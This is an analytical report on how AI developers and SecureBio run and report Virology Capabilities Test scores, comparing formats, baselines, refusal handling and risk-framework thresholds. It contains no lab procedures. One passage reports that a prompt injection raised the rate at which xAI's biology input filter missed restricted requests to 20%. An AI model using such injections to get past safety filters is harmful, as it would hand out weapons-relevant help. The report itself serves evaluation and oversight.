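In the cards for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", the industry body that supported the test. Anthropic does not say that the labs have agreed on how to run it, so their scores may not be comparable.

Companies use the same laboratory questions and answer key. For a common procedure, they would also have to agree on the answer format, the example questions, the tools, the amount of reasoning, which model snapshot to test and how to treat refusals.

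The companies clearly had no such procedure at first, because OpenAI was still using the single-answer format when Anthropic published the sentence in May 2025. They now use the same format, but their thresholds and treatment of refusals still differ.

Claude Sonnet 3.7's scores suggest how much the testing procedure can matter even when the format is the same. SecureBio measured the model at 30.8% in its launch results. Anthropic described Opus 4 as only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, and later gave Opus 4's score as 41.1%. If that figure matches the original chart, Sonnet 3.7 probably scored in the high thirties in Anthropic's run, several points higher than in SecureBio's. Anthropic's example questions, search tools or choice of the best snapshot could all have contributed.

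TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks this capability across models, relies on the stronger reading of Anthropic's statement. TakeOverBench chose the VCT because it thought the statement made the test "closer to an agreed cross-lab measurement standard" than the alternatives. The page's table ranks Opus 4.5 first with 48%, which matches Anthropic's own best-snapshot result, and OpenAI's o3 second with 44%, which matches SecureBio's launch run. The only source the page gives is the paper that introduced the VCT, which came out seven months before Opus 4.5.

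The same table lists Sonnet 3.7 at 31% and Opus 4.1 at 43%. Some of that 12-point increase in six months probably comes from the change of tester, though a reader would attribute all of it to improvement in Claude. The VCT is a sensible choice for such a page because so many developers report it, but the table would be more useful if it showed who tested each model.

### The chart in Anthropic's biorisk article

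Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) is for readers who doubt that a general-purpose chatbot could matter to biological weapons. Anthropic answers them partly with a chart of Claude's VCT scores, and writes that within a year Claude went from "underperforming world-class experts" to comfortably exceeding them.

The expert line on the chart represents scientists who answered questions in their own speciality, so it is the same baseline Anthropic uses in its system cards. Anthropic points this out because it means Claude outscored specialists on their own subjects, and did not win just by knowing a little about every branch of virology.

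"World-class" is probably too strong. If the 36 people in the baseline had about as much research experience as the virologists who wrote the questions, they were competent specialists, but most were not leaders of their field.

Anthropic's text does not name the models at the start and end of the year. In the results Chow reported, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already above the expert average. If Anthropic's own results were similar, the last Claude model to score below that average came out before June 2024. Claude would then have passed the expert average more than a year before the article appeared in September 2025, and almost a year before SecureBio published the test.

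Anthropic rests its argument on trials with people rather than on the chart, because it says it needs to know more than how well a model does on a quiz. In one kind of trial, participants had up to two days to plan how they would obtain a biological weapon. Those who could use a Claude 4 model without safeguards got much higher marks from biodefence experts than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained fewer critical failures.

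A laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight participants carried out basic procedures, found no evidence that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. If so, the skill the VCT measures matters less to a novice's chances of success than its designers assumed, but such a small, basic trial is weak evidence either way.

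### What the score can decide under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. In 2025 the relevant level for biology was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had applied this level's stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in case the model could help people with basic technical training make weapons.

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that it does not yet have the dangerous ability being tested, but a good result only means that the test can no longer provide that reassurance. A rule-in test has a higher bar and can provide evidence of danger, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision after looking at all the evidence.

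Anthropic used the VCT as a rule-out test, in which a score below the expert average of 22.1% would have been evidence that a model did not need ASL-3 safeguards. By the time of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had declared the test "no longer valid as a rule-out" because all the models it was comparing had scored above that average.

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both beat the expert average, but in September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had applied ASL-3 protections only to the Opus 4 family. Two other tests, in which the model works through a long virology task from beginning to end, separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 much more clearly. A score below 50% counts as reassuring and one above 80% as positive evidence of danger. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on the two tasks, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%.

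The VCT could still be useful for comparing models. Anthropic did not run trials with people for Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model ASL-3 safeguards partly because the model's results on automated tests were similar to those of Opus 4, which already had them. Their VCT scores were 1.4 points apart. A few points of error don't matter for this purpose, because the scores only need to show that two models are roughly alike.

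In its summer 2026 cards, Anthropic uses two new categories. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons and has much the same definition as the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic treats the VCT as relevant only to CB-1, and now calls a score of 22.1% or more "notable".

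Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 on the VCT and that the two models were close on the other automated biology tests, but it concluded that Mythos 5 was more capable for CB-2 purposes. One reason was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to plan and carry out a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second because it kept getting stuck checking its own work, a weakness that a test made up of single questions cannot detect.

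Even for CB-1, Anthropic draws a cautious conclusion from scores more than twice the expert average. It wrote that Mythos 5.1's results on the VCT and other automated tests, together with the rest of the evidence, support the view that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model crosses that threshold, and applies the safeguards as a precaution. It later treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too, with the same protections as Opus 5. For models like these, a few more points on the VCT would not change the safeguards. A score below 22.1% could still matter for a much weaker model, if it gave Anthropic a reason to leave the protections off.

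## xAI: overall scores and a separate biosecurity subset

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has published higher VCT scores than OpenAI or Anthropic and fewer details of how it tested. Its score rose from 60% for Grok 4 in August 2025 to 67.4% for Grok 4.6 a year later. In 2025, however, xAI used only the questions without images. It has probably added the others since, in which case the two scores come from different sets of questions.

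### Scores from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the company appeared to be breaking with industry standards. The VCT results followed in August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4 API, the version for businesses, scored 60%, and Grok 4 Web, the version in xAI's consumer apps, scored 71%.

In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a Virology Capabilities Test score of 61% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a lower score of 54%. By July 2026 the company was also trading as SpaceXAI, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported 65.5%. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported 67.4%.

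| Model card | Model | VCT score (%) | Questions used | Expert average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4 API | 60 | Text-only | 22.1% |
| | Grok 4 Web | 71 | | |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61 | Text-only | 22% |
| | Grok 4 | 60 | | |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 54 | Not stated | 22% |
| | Grok 4 | 55 | | |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 65.5 | Not stated | None |
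| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 67.4 | Not stated | None |

Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026 with a larger base model, but SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has no VCT score, so Grok 4.6's appears to be the latest. The announcement's only biology result is 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark.

The text-only subset has 101 questions. If xAI used all of them, Grok 4.1's lead of one percentage point over Grok 4 amounts to a single question. With so few questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way from chance alone.

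xAI does not explain the 11-point gap between the two versions of Grok 4, which amounts to about 11 questions. The consumer version, which scored higher on the VCT, may have had web search or different instructions. But it scored lower than the API version on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (44% versus 47%). Chance could account for much of the VCT gap.

xAI compared both scores with the experts' 22.1% and called the results superhuman. The experts had answered questions drawn from the whole test, including those with images, so the comparison is uneven. The lead is so large that the mismatch probably does not change the conclusion.

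### Why Grok 4's score fell from 60% to 55%

In the April 2026 card, xAI lowered the VCT score of Grok 4, a model it had released nine months earlier, from 60% to 55% without giving a reason. The other Grok 4 results on biology, chemistry and hacking tests that appear in both this card and the previous one are all the same, so xAI must have changed something about the VCT in particular.

The most likely change is that xAI added the questions with images. It stated in both 2025 cards that it used only text questions, but left that statement out in April 2026. If Grok 4 correctly answered 60% of the 101 text questions and 55% of all 322 questions, it got about 53% of the image questions right, which is plausible.

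There is some evidence against this. On FigQA, a multiple-choice test about figures in biology papers, Grok 4 scored 29% and Grok 4.20 scored 66%, an improvement xAI credits to training on images. That improvement should also have raised its score on a virology test with images, but Grok 4.20 scored one point lower than Grok 4. Perhaps reading a chart has little to do with judging a photograph of cells. Or xAI may have switched to VCT-v2, SecureBio's harder revision, and used only the text questions.

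In the next two cards, SpaceXAI describes the VCT as a set of "multimodal virology problems". This suggests that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 also answered the image questions, although the phrase may only describe the benchmark.

### What the cards leave out

None of the five cards gives the number of VCT questions, the number of runs behind each score or how refusals were treated. The answer format is also uncertain. xAI calls the VCT a "multiple-choice benchmark" in the Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 cards, which could mean one correct option or several. The comparison with the experts' 22% suggests the multiple-response format, because the experts answered in that format. For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI gives neither a format nor a human score.

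xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 had access to internal tools during its evaluations, but did not say whether the model could use them on the VCT. Grok 4.20 can also run as a team of agents, but xAI tested only the single-agent version on the VCT.

xAI removed safeguards for the 2025 tests and reported Grok 4.20's results from before it applied them. The original version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* did not mention safeguards for the VCT and said that SpaceXAI had left them on for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The revised version says that SpaceXAI ran all these tests without safeguards. The VCT and WMDP scores are the same to the first decimal place in both versions, so SpaceXAI probably corrected the description without repeating the tests.

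Results on another test in the same cards are a reason to treat the high VCT scores with caution. SpaceXAI reported 87.0% for Grok 4.5 on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, while OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on a test of the same name. The companies probably used different questions, or one graded more leniently, since it is hard to believe that Grok 4.5 is twice as good at finding mistakes in protocols as a strong OpenAI model released two months later. The VCT's fixed answer key leaves less room for such differences, but SpaceXAI's description doesn't give enough detail to rule them out.

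### The "Biosecurity VCT"

Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on a test that SpaceXAI calls the Biosecurity VCT, 19.6 points below its score on the main test. Grok 4.5 scored 44.1%, which was 21.4 points below its main score.

SpaceXAI describes the Biosecurity VCT as an "internal biosecurity companion to VCT". The name suggests a subset of SecureBio's 322 questions, but SpaceXAI may have written its own. The card gives the test the same reference number as the VCT, which suggests a close connection, because SpaceXAI says it leaves internal tests out of the reference list. SpaceXAI does not explain how it chose the questions or say how many there are, and no other developer appears to report a score on them.

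The scoring is also unclear. The test mixes questions that a model should answer with questions it should refuse, and SpaceXAI reports one accuracy figure for both kinds together. If a refusal counts as the right response to the second kind, the score measures caution as well as skill in virology. Suppose that half the questions are of each kind, and that Grok 4.6 gets 67.4% of the first kind right, as on the main test. It would reach 47.8% overall by refusing only 28% of the second kind:

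$$0.5 \times 67.4 + 0.5 \times 28.2 = 47.8$$

In that case, the whole gap would come from Grok failing to refuse, and Grok would be equally good at virology on both tests. SpaceXAI ran the test without its production safeguards, which would make refusals rarer. If accuracy instead means answering every question correctly, the biosecurity questions are much harder for Grok. SpaceXAI doesn't report separate scores that would show which reading is correct.

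SpaceXAI has a reason to test both kinds of question together. In a post about LatchBio's benchmark, the company writes that refusing routine biological work can weaken outbreak detection, and that it considers this risk as serious as helping someone who intends harm.

xAI's card gives Grok 4.6 scores of 47.8% and 67.4% on two different tests with "VCT" in their names. The lower score would put it level with Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, while the higher one is above every score in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards. Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 on both tests, by 1.9 points on the main test and 3.7 on the companion.

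### Grok 4.1's 61% and SecureBio's record of 52.0%

xAI reported 61% for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Five months later, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and wrote that 52.0% was the highest VCT score it had measured.

The text-only subset is the explanation with the best support, because xAI states plainly that Grok 4.1 answered only those questions. (The score aggregator LLM Stats lists the 61% without this condition.) To find out whether the subset could explain the whole difference, let $x$ be the share of the 221 image questions that Grok 4.1 would have got right. Its score on the full test would equal SecureBio's record if

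$$\frac{0.61 \times 101 + 221x}{322} = 0.52, \qquad x \approx 0.48.$$

Any lower share would put Grok 4.1 below the record. That is quite possible, since the model scored 34% on FigQA, where people scored 77%.

But Grok 4's revised score suggests that images are only part of the explanation. If its 55% is a result on the full test, adding the images lowered Grok 4's score by about five points. A similar drop would bring Grok 4.1 to about 56%, still above 52.0%. Grok 4.20's 54%, which xAI published in April 2026, is also higher than SecureBio's record.

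The test settings could account for a few more points. xAI switched safeguards off and may have used different prompts, tools or amounts of reasoning from SecureBio. The cards give too little detail to test this, but such differences are not unique to xAI. In the same month, Anthropic's own test of Claude Mythos Preview produced a score of 57.4%, also above SecureBio's record.

Single-answer questions could have raised Grok's scores even more. The only support for this explanation in the cards is the ambiguous phrase "multiple-choice", and xAI's use of the 22% baseline is evidence against it.

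It is also possible that SecureBio had never tested Grok. Its record covers only models it ran itself, and the launch results listed earlier include no Grok model. According to the card, xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 to unnamed outside evaluators, who tested its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. The card does not mention an outside test of the model's virology skills.

The two statements therefore do not contradict each other. xAI published a score on the text-only subset, which is about a third of the test, and SecureBio was describing its own measurements. The use of that subset probably explains at least half of the nine-point difference, but the cause of the rest is unclear from the documents.

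### The VCT in xAI's risk framework

In 2025, xAI used the VCT as evidence that it needed extra safeguards. It named biology as the area of highest concern for Grok 4 because the model scored well above human experts. In response, xAI put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps towards a biological weapon. It added that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

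xAI measured the safeguards separately. With Grok 4.1, the input filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the request included a prompt injection, text written to trick the system. xAI also warned that the human baselines probably underestimate experts who know a particular question's subject well. That warning applies less to the VCT than to most tests, because its baseline already comes from specialists.

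xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sorts the behaviour it assesses into three groups: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and dual-use capabilities. The VCT belongs to the last group. In the summer 2026 cards, SpaceXAI calls it a "safety-threshold evaluation", and concludes that Grok 4.6 is below the framework's thresholds for dual-use knowledge. SpaceXAI takes this to mean that the model would give limited practical help to someone who already has training.

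The cards do not give a threshold for the VCT, so outside readers cannot check the conclusion. Grok 4.6's 67.4% is more than twice OpenAI's threshold of 31% and three times the expert average that Anthropic uses. SpaceXAI must therefore have set a much higher threshold or combined the VCT with other tests.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Grok 4 card. In August 2025, xAI treated 60% on the text questions as superhuman and as a reason for new filters. A year later, SpaceXAI considered a higher score, probably on the full test, to be below the level of concern. Its 2026 conclusion may differ partly because it is about people with training, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic worry mainly about novices. But the virologists who averaged 22.1% were trained too, so the VCT score only weakly supports the claim that Grok could do little for such people.

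SpaceXAI still trains Grok 4.6 to refuse help with biological weapons, and reports that the model refused every dangerous biology request in an internal test. xAI put filters on all its products for Grok 4, but SpaceXAI says that for Grok 4.6 these filters apply on "some deployment surfaces".

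## Google DeepMind and Reflection: other versions of the questions

Google DeepMind has run SecureBio's virology questions on its Gemini models since at least mid-2025, but it shows the results only in charts. Reflection gives exact scores for its model Beam and several competitors. The two companies used different versions of the questions, and neither version matches the one OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind started with an early single-answer set, and Reflection used only the text questions from SecureBio's revised test.

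### Gemini 2.5 and the early single-answer set

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "SecureBio VMQA single-choice" as one of three outside benchmarks for biology and chemistry. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025), VMQA is an earlier version of the VCT. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that the VMQA questions differed slightly from the final ones, and that OpenAI also used an early version when it tested o3.

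Google DeepMind shuffled the answer options and reported the average of 100 runs of each benchmark, because language models sometimes choose an option for its position in the list and their answers vary between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark. Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored higher still.

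Google DeepMind labelled the confidence intervals on its chart, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their virology results that spring, but it gave no human score. In the outside review, Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology result at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable reporting criteria. The reviewers redrew the chart with expert scores added. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the other three. For virology, however, the reviewers note in their caption that the redrawn chart compares the model's single-answer score with the experts' multiple-response score.

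### Why single-answer scores cannot be converted

No simple correction would fix that chart, because models with the same single-answer score can have different multiple-response scores. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, but when SecureBio tested them in the multiple-response format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Subtracting the points expected from guessing would lower both single-answer scores equally and leave them identical.

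A model can find the best option without judging all the others correctly. Suppose that whenever a model gets the whole set right, it would also have chosen the correct single answer. Then the share of its correct single answers that survive the harder format is

$$\frac{35}{59} \approx 0.59 \ \text{for o1}, \qquad \frac{44}{59} \approx 0.75 \ \text{for o3}.$$

On this reading, the two models found the best option equally often, but o3 was much better at judging the remaining statements. The calculation is rough because OpenAI and SecureBio ran separate tests on slightly different questions.

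The reviewers suggest that the tie may mean the easier format is saturated. That is possible, although 59% would be a low ceiling unless experts disagree about the answers to many questions. Chance could also have hidden a real difference of a few points.

Google DeepMind's single-answer result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is useful for tracking progress within the Gemini family, but not for judging whether Gemini was ahead of Claude. SecureBio's launch result of 37.6% is better for that comparison because SecureBio ran both companies' models in the multiple-response format.

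### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

By November 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped the name VMQA. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the test "Securebio VCT" and describes it as a test of troubleshooting complex virology protocols. The description does not specify whether the questions are single-answer or multiple-response, and the scores again appear only in a chart.

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of general laboratory biology tests, with an especially large gain on cloning problems. Their VCT scores showed no statistically significant difference. If Google DeepMind was still using single-answer questions, the format could have hidden an improvement, as it may have with o1 and o3. If it had switched to multiple-response questions, the result is better evidence that the two models were about equally good at virology. Even then,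 it was some progress for Gemini 3 Pro to match a model designed to spend extra computation on each answer.

The virology score had little visible effect on Google DeepMind's risk ratings. The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Google DeepMind judged that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It based this judgment mainly on the model's general capabilities and on red-teaming by 15 experts, who estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web search with some parts of an attack.

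Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold three months later, although its VCT score was statistically indistinguishable from Deep Think's and its LAB-Bench scores were higher. Google DeepMind had changed its definition of the critical level in the meantime. The definition used to refer to significant help with dual-use scientific protocols for someone with few resources. It now refers to the additional harm expected in particular scenarios, and also covers people with moderate resources. Google DeepMind treats question scores as indirect signals, because the knowledge tested is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It gives no VCT score that would trigger an alert.

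Google DeepMind published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model that SecureBio found to outscore every virologist in its baseline, and gave no detailed virology result at the model's release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the card gave only a quick summary of the frontier safety tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer. Its part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has about five pages on the assessment of the critical capability level and about one on "Additional static evaluations", the heading under which a fixed set of questions like the VCT would fit. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up 80% of the company's biological evaluations, so fixed question sets seem to have become somewhat less important.

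### The questions Reflection used for Beam

Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, Reflection says its questions came from the text-only part of VCT-v2, in the version SecureBio released on 24 July 2026. Of the 279 questions in VCT-v2, Reflection used all 107 text questions and left out the 172 that need an image.

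| Version | Image questions | Text-only questions | Total | Text-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, April 2025 | 221 | 101 | 322 | 31% |
| VCT-v2, July 2026 release | 172 | 107 | 279 | 38% |

SecureBio revised the test to make it harder to answer by shortcuts. The revised test has 49 fewer image questions and six more text questions. At least six of the text questions must therefore be new, or be image questions that SecureBio rewrote to work without the picture.

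The different mix of text and image questions has only a small effect on an overall score. A model that gets 60% of text questions and 50% of image questions right would score 53.1% with the original proportions and 53.8% with the new ones. Changes to the questions themselves could affect scores much more, but the counts don't show by how much.

"Text-only VCT" can now refer to two sets of questions. Grok 4.1's 61%, from November 2025, almost certainly comes from the original 101 questions, and Beam's result comes from the revised 107. Beam's lower score is therefore weak evidence that it is worse at virology than Grok 4.1. The full test also has two versions. OpenAI reported 322 questions for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which suggests that it was still using the original two months after the revised version was released in July.

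### The experts' 21.1%

Reflection compares the models with an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only subset. It credits SecureBio for the expert scores on three other biology tests in the same report, but gives no source for this one. SecureBio may have recalculated the average from the original virologists' answers to text questions. If so, it would be less precise than the 22.1% average for the whole test, because only some of each virologist's questions were text-only. Any new questions would also need new expert answers.

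The figure is still useful for judging the scores of other developers. xAI compared Grok's text-only results with an expert average that included image questions. Suppose that 21.1% also holds for the text questions in the original test, and that the experts' sets had the same proportion of images as the test as a whole. Their score $x$ on the image questions would then be given by

$$\frac{101 \times 21.1 + 221x}{322} = 22.1, \qquad x \approx 22.6.$$

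The experts would have done about equally well with and without images. In that case, xAI's use of the wrong baseline understated Grok's lead over the experts by about one point, which is trivial beside a lead of nearly 40 points.

### Beam's score and the models beside it

Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models itself, so all the scores come from the same procedure. Each model answered all 107 questions three times, with no tools or example questions and at its highest reasoning setting. Reflection used the multiple-response format and exact-match scoring. Some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which would have made some clear answers count as missing, so Reflection corrected for this.

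The table shows the six models whose scores Reflection gives in its text. The number of correct attempts is calculated from the percentages, with 321 attempts per model (three runs of 107 questions).

| Model | Correct attempts out of 321 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 181 | 56.4 |
| Inkling 1T | 178 | 55.5 |
| Beam | 167 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 167 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 162 | 50.5 |
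| Kimi K2.6 | 162 | 50.5 |
| Expert virologists | – | 21.1 |

Beam leads the two Kimi models by five attempts across the three runs, or fewer than two questions per run. GLM-5.2 leads Beam by about five questions per run. Running the test three times reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but the sample is still only 107 virology questions.

The two Kimi models also tied, although K3 is newer, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 came first on SecureBio's molecular biology test with 59.3%, and Beam came eighth with 48.5%. Beam came first on a SecureBio test about human pathogens with 61%, but only one point separated the top five models. A model's rank in the virology table is therefore a poor guide to its rank on related tests.

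Refusals may have cost Beam a little. Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and did not record how many there were. On World-Class Biology, a set of open-ended questions for which it did keep count, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. If Beam refused as often on the VCT, its refusal-corrected score would be about

$$\frac{52.0}{100 - 4.9} \approx 54.7\%.$$

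That is close to Inkling 1T's uncorrected score. However, multiple-response questions about routine methods may prompt fewer refusals, and Inkling's score might also rise after a correction.

Reflection warns that its results apply only to the text-only subset, not to the complete test. It adds that the VCT does not measure whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether someone could carry out the work in a laboratory or how much the model would improve a person's results. Beam's 52% is not directly comparable with Claude Mythos 5.1's 58%, because the two results differ in whether the model had to read images and probably also in the version of the questions.

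### What Beam's score meant for its release

Reflection judged Beam mainly against other open-weight models. Under its Open Safety Framework, it rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which means the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable models that people can already download. GLM-5.2 and Inkling 1T had higher virology scores, so Beam's score fits this rating even though it is 31 points above the experts' score.

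OpenAI and Anthropic treat a score well above a human threshold as a reason for caution, whatever their competitors have released. Reflection's approach has some merit, since withholding Beam would do little to stop someone who could use GLM-5.2 instead. But its standard becomes easier to meet each time anyone releases a capable model. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of releases could raise the overall risk considerably even if no single release counts as a material change.

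Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the ten in the Beam group and eight of the ten in the Kimi group scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The many zeros give that conclusion some support, and they are striking because both models score more than twice as high as the experts on virology questions. But the trial had no comparison group without AI, so it could not measure how much the models helped. Refusals could also have kept the scores low, in which case the zeros would show little about what the models know.

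### Justen's earlier study of the text-only subset

Lennart Justen, one of the VCT's authors, had already used only the text questions in a 2025 study that tracked language models' progress in biology over three years. Justen tested 27 models from all the major AI companies, without tools, on eight benchmarks. Besides the VCT's text questions, these included parts of LAB-Bench, the biology questions from three broader tests (GPQA, MMLU and WMDP), and PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers.

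The best score on the VCT questions rose more than fourfold over the period. OpenAI's o3, the best model by the end, scored about twice as high as the expert virologists. If the experts averaged about 22%, o3 scored about 44%, and the best model at the start scored no more than about 11%. The best scores on GPQA's biology questions and two parts of LAB-Bench more than doubled. MMLU, WMDP and PubMedQA showed signs of saturation, so the VCT questions were among the better measures of progress at the time.

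Justen also put the scores on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{model accuracy} - \text{expert accuracy}}{1 - \text{expert accuracy}}$$

A model that matches the experts gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. With the approximate figures above, o3 gets $(0.44 - 0.22)/(1 - 0.22) \approx 0.28$. Its raw score is twice the experts' and a little more than a quarter of the way from theirs to a perfect score.

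In SecureBio's launch results for the full test, o3 also scored about twice as high as the experts, so leaving out the images seems to have barely affected its lead. Leaving them out could matter more for a model that is weaker at reading images, as Grok 4.1 appears to be. SecureBio's own testing reports avoid this problem by charting the full test and the text-only subset separately.

### Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers

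SecureBio's February 2026 list of companies that had cited its benchmarks in model cards or risk frameworks included Meta, but not Amazon or any Chinese developer. The list covered all of SecureBio's benchmarks, so Meta's inclusion does not show that it publishes VCT scores. Reflection has text-only results for several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whether or not their developers report VCT scores themselves.

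## SecureBio's own runs of many developers' models

Most of the scores so far come from companies testing their own models, each in its own way. SecureBio also runs the VCT on many developers' models, using the same questions and scoring for all of them. In these runs, the best models of late 2026 score about 60%, compared with 44% for the best model when the test came out. SecureBio's results are the closest thing to a common measurement, though some testing conditions still differ between models.

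### The dashboard

SecureBio announced its public "Trends in Biology" dashboard in June 2026. At launch it covered nine AI companies, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures, with the VCT as the flagship. Cai had shown an unfinished version in the talk on biology tests, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $18,550 for such a dashboard.

SecureBio calculates all the scores with one standardised pipeline and runs each test with identical configurations. Each model's score on the VCT charts is the average of at least ten complete runs (epochs) through the test's 322 questions, which makes at least 3,220 answers per model.

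SecureBio gives models from different developers the same questions and images, and it treats their refusals the same way. This removes most of the problems that make the companies' own figures hard to compare.

SecureBio also combines its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. This method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. Such an index could still distinguish between models after the VCT has saturated, and SecureBio wants to use the dashboard to notice when a test saturates.

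### Conditions that can still differ

Reasoning effort, or how long a model thinks before it answers, is hard to standardise across models because each company has its own settings and some older models have none. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at OpenAI's "xhigh" setting.

The harness, the software that manages a model's instructions, tools and memory, can also differ. In its main results for GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio charted a version running in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its coding agent, and put the scores without Codex in a footnote. Sol scored 68% both with and without Codex on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge. The harness could matter more on other tests, and another company's model would not normally run in Codex.

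A bigger difference is how much access SecureBio had to each model. According to its reports, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release. OpenAI provided versions without its usual biology filters, which are separate programs that block hazardous requests before the model can answer. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance out of the newer models. A competitor's model that SecureBio tests only through its public interface has neither advantage.

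The public interface also changes after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, the organisation's set of 542 prompts that a model should either refuse or answer. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the prompts it was supposed to answer. A week later it answered 56.7%, because Anthropic's filters blocked fewer of them. Over the same autumn, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. These are not VCT results, but a filter that blocks harmless biology can also block VCT questions, so which VCT questions get past the filter may depend on the week of the test.

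SecureBio's scores for the same model can differ between reports. In April, it reported that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology. A few months later, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. The first figure came from a pre-release checkpoint, and the second may have come from the released model, a different harness or a revised grading procedure. VCT scores should be more stable because they do not depend on a grader's judgment.

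### GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The table shows SecureBio's VCT results for the four OpenAI models, all on the full test with images.

| Model | Release | Version and conditions | VCT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Later of two checkpoints, "xhigh" effort, filters off, no refusals | 52.0 ± 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Filters off, without the Codex harness | About 54 |
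| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Pre-release version, refused questions left out | About 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | First version tested, filters off, refused questions left out | About 61 |

The "± 0.3" describes how much GPT-5.5's average varies with repeated runs, and it leaves out other sources of error.

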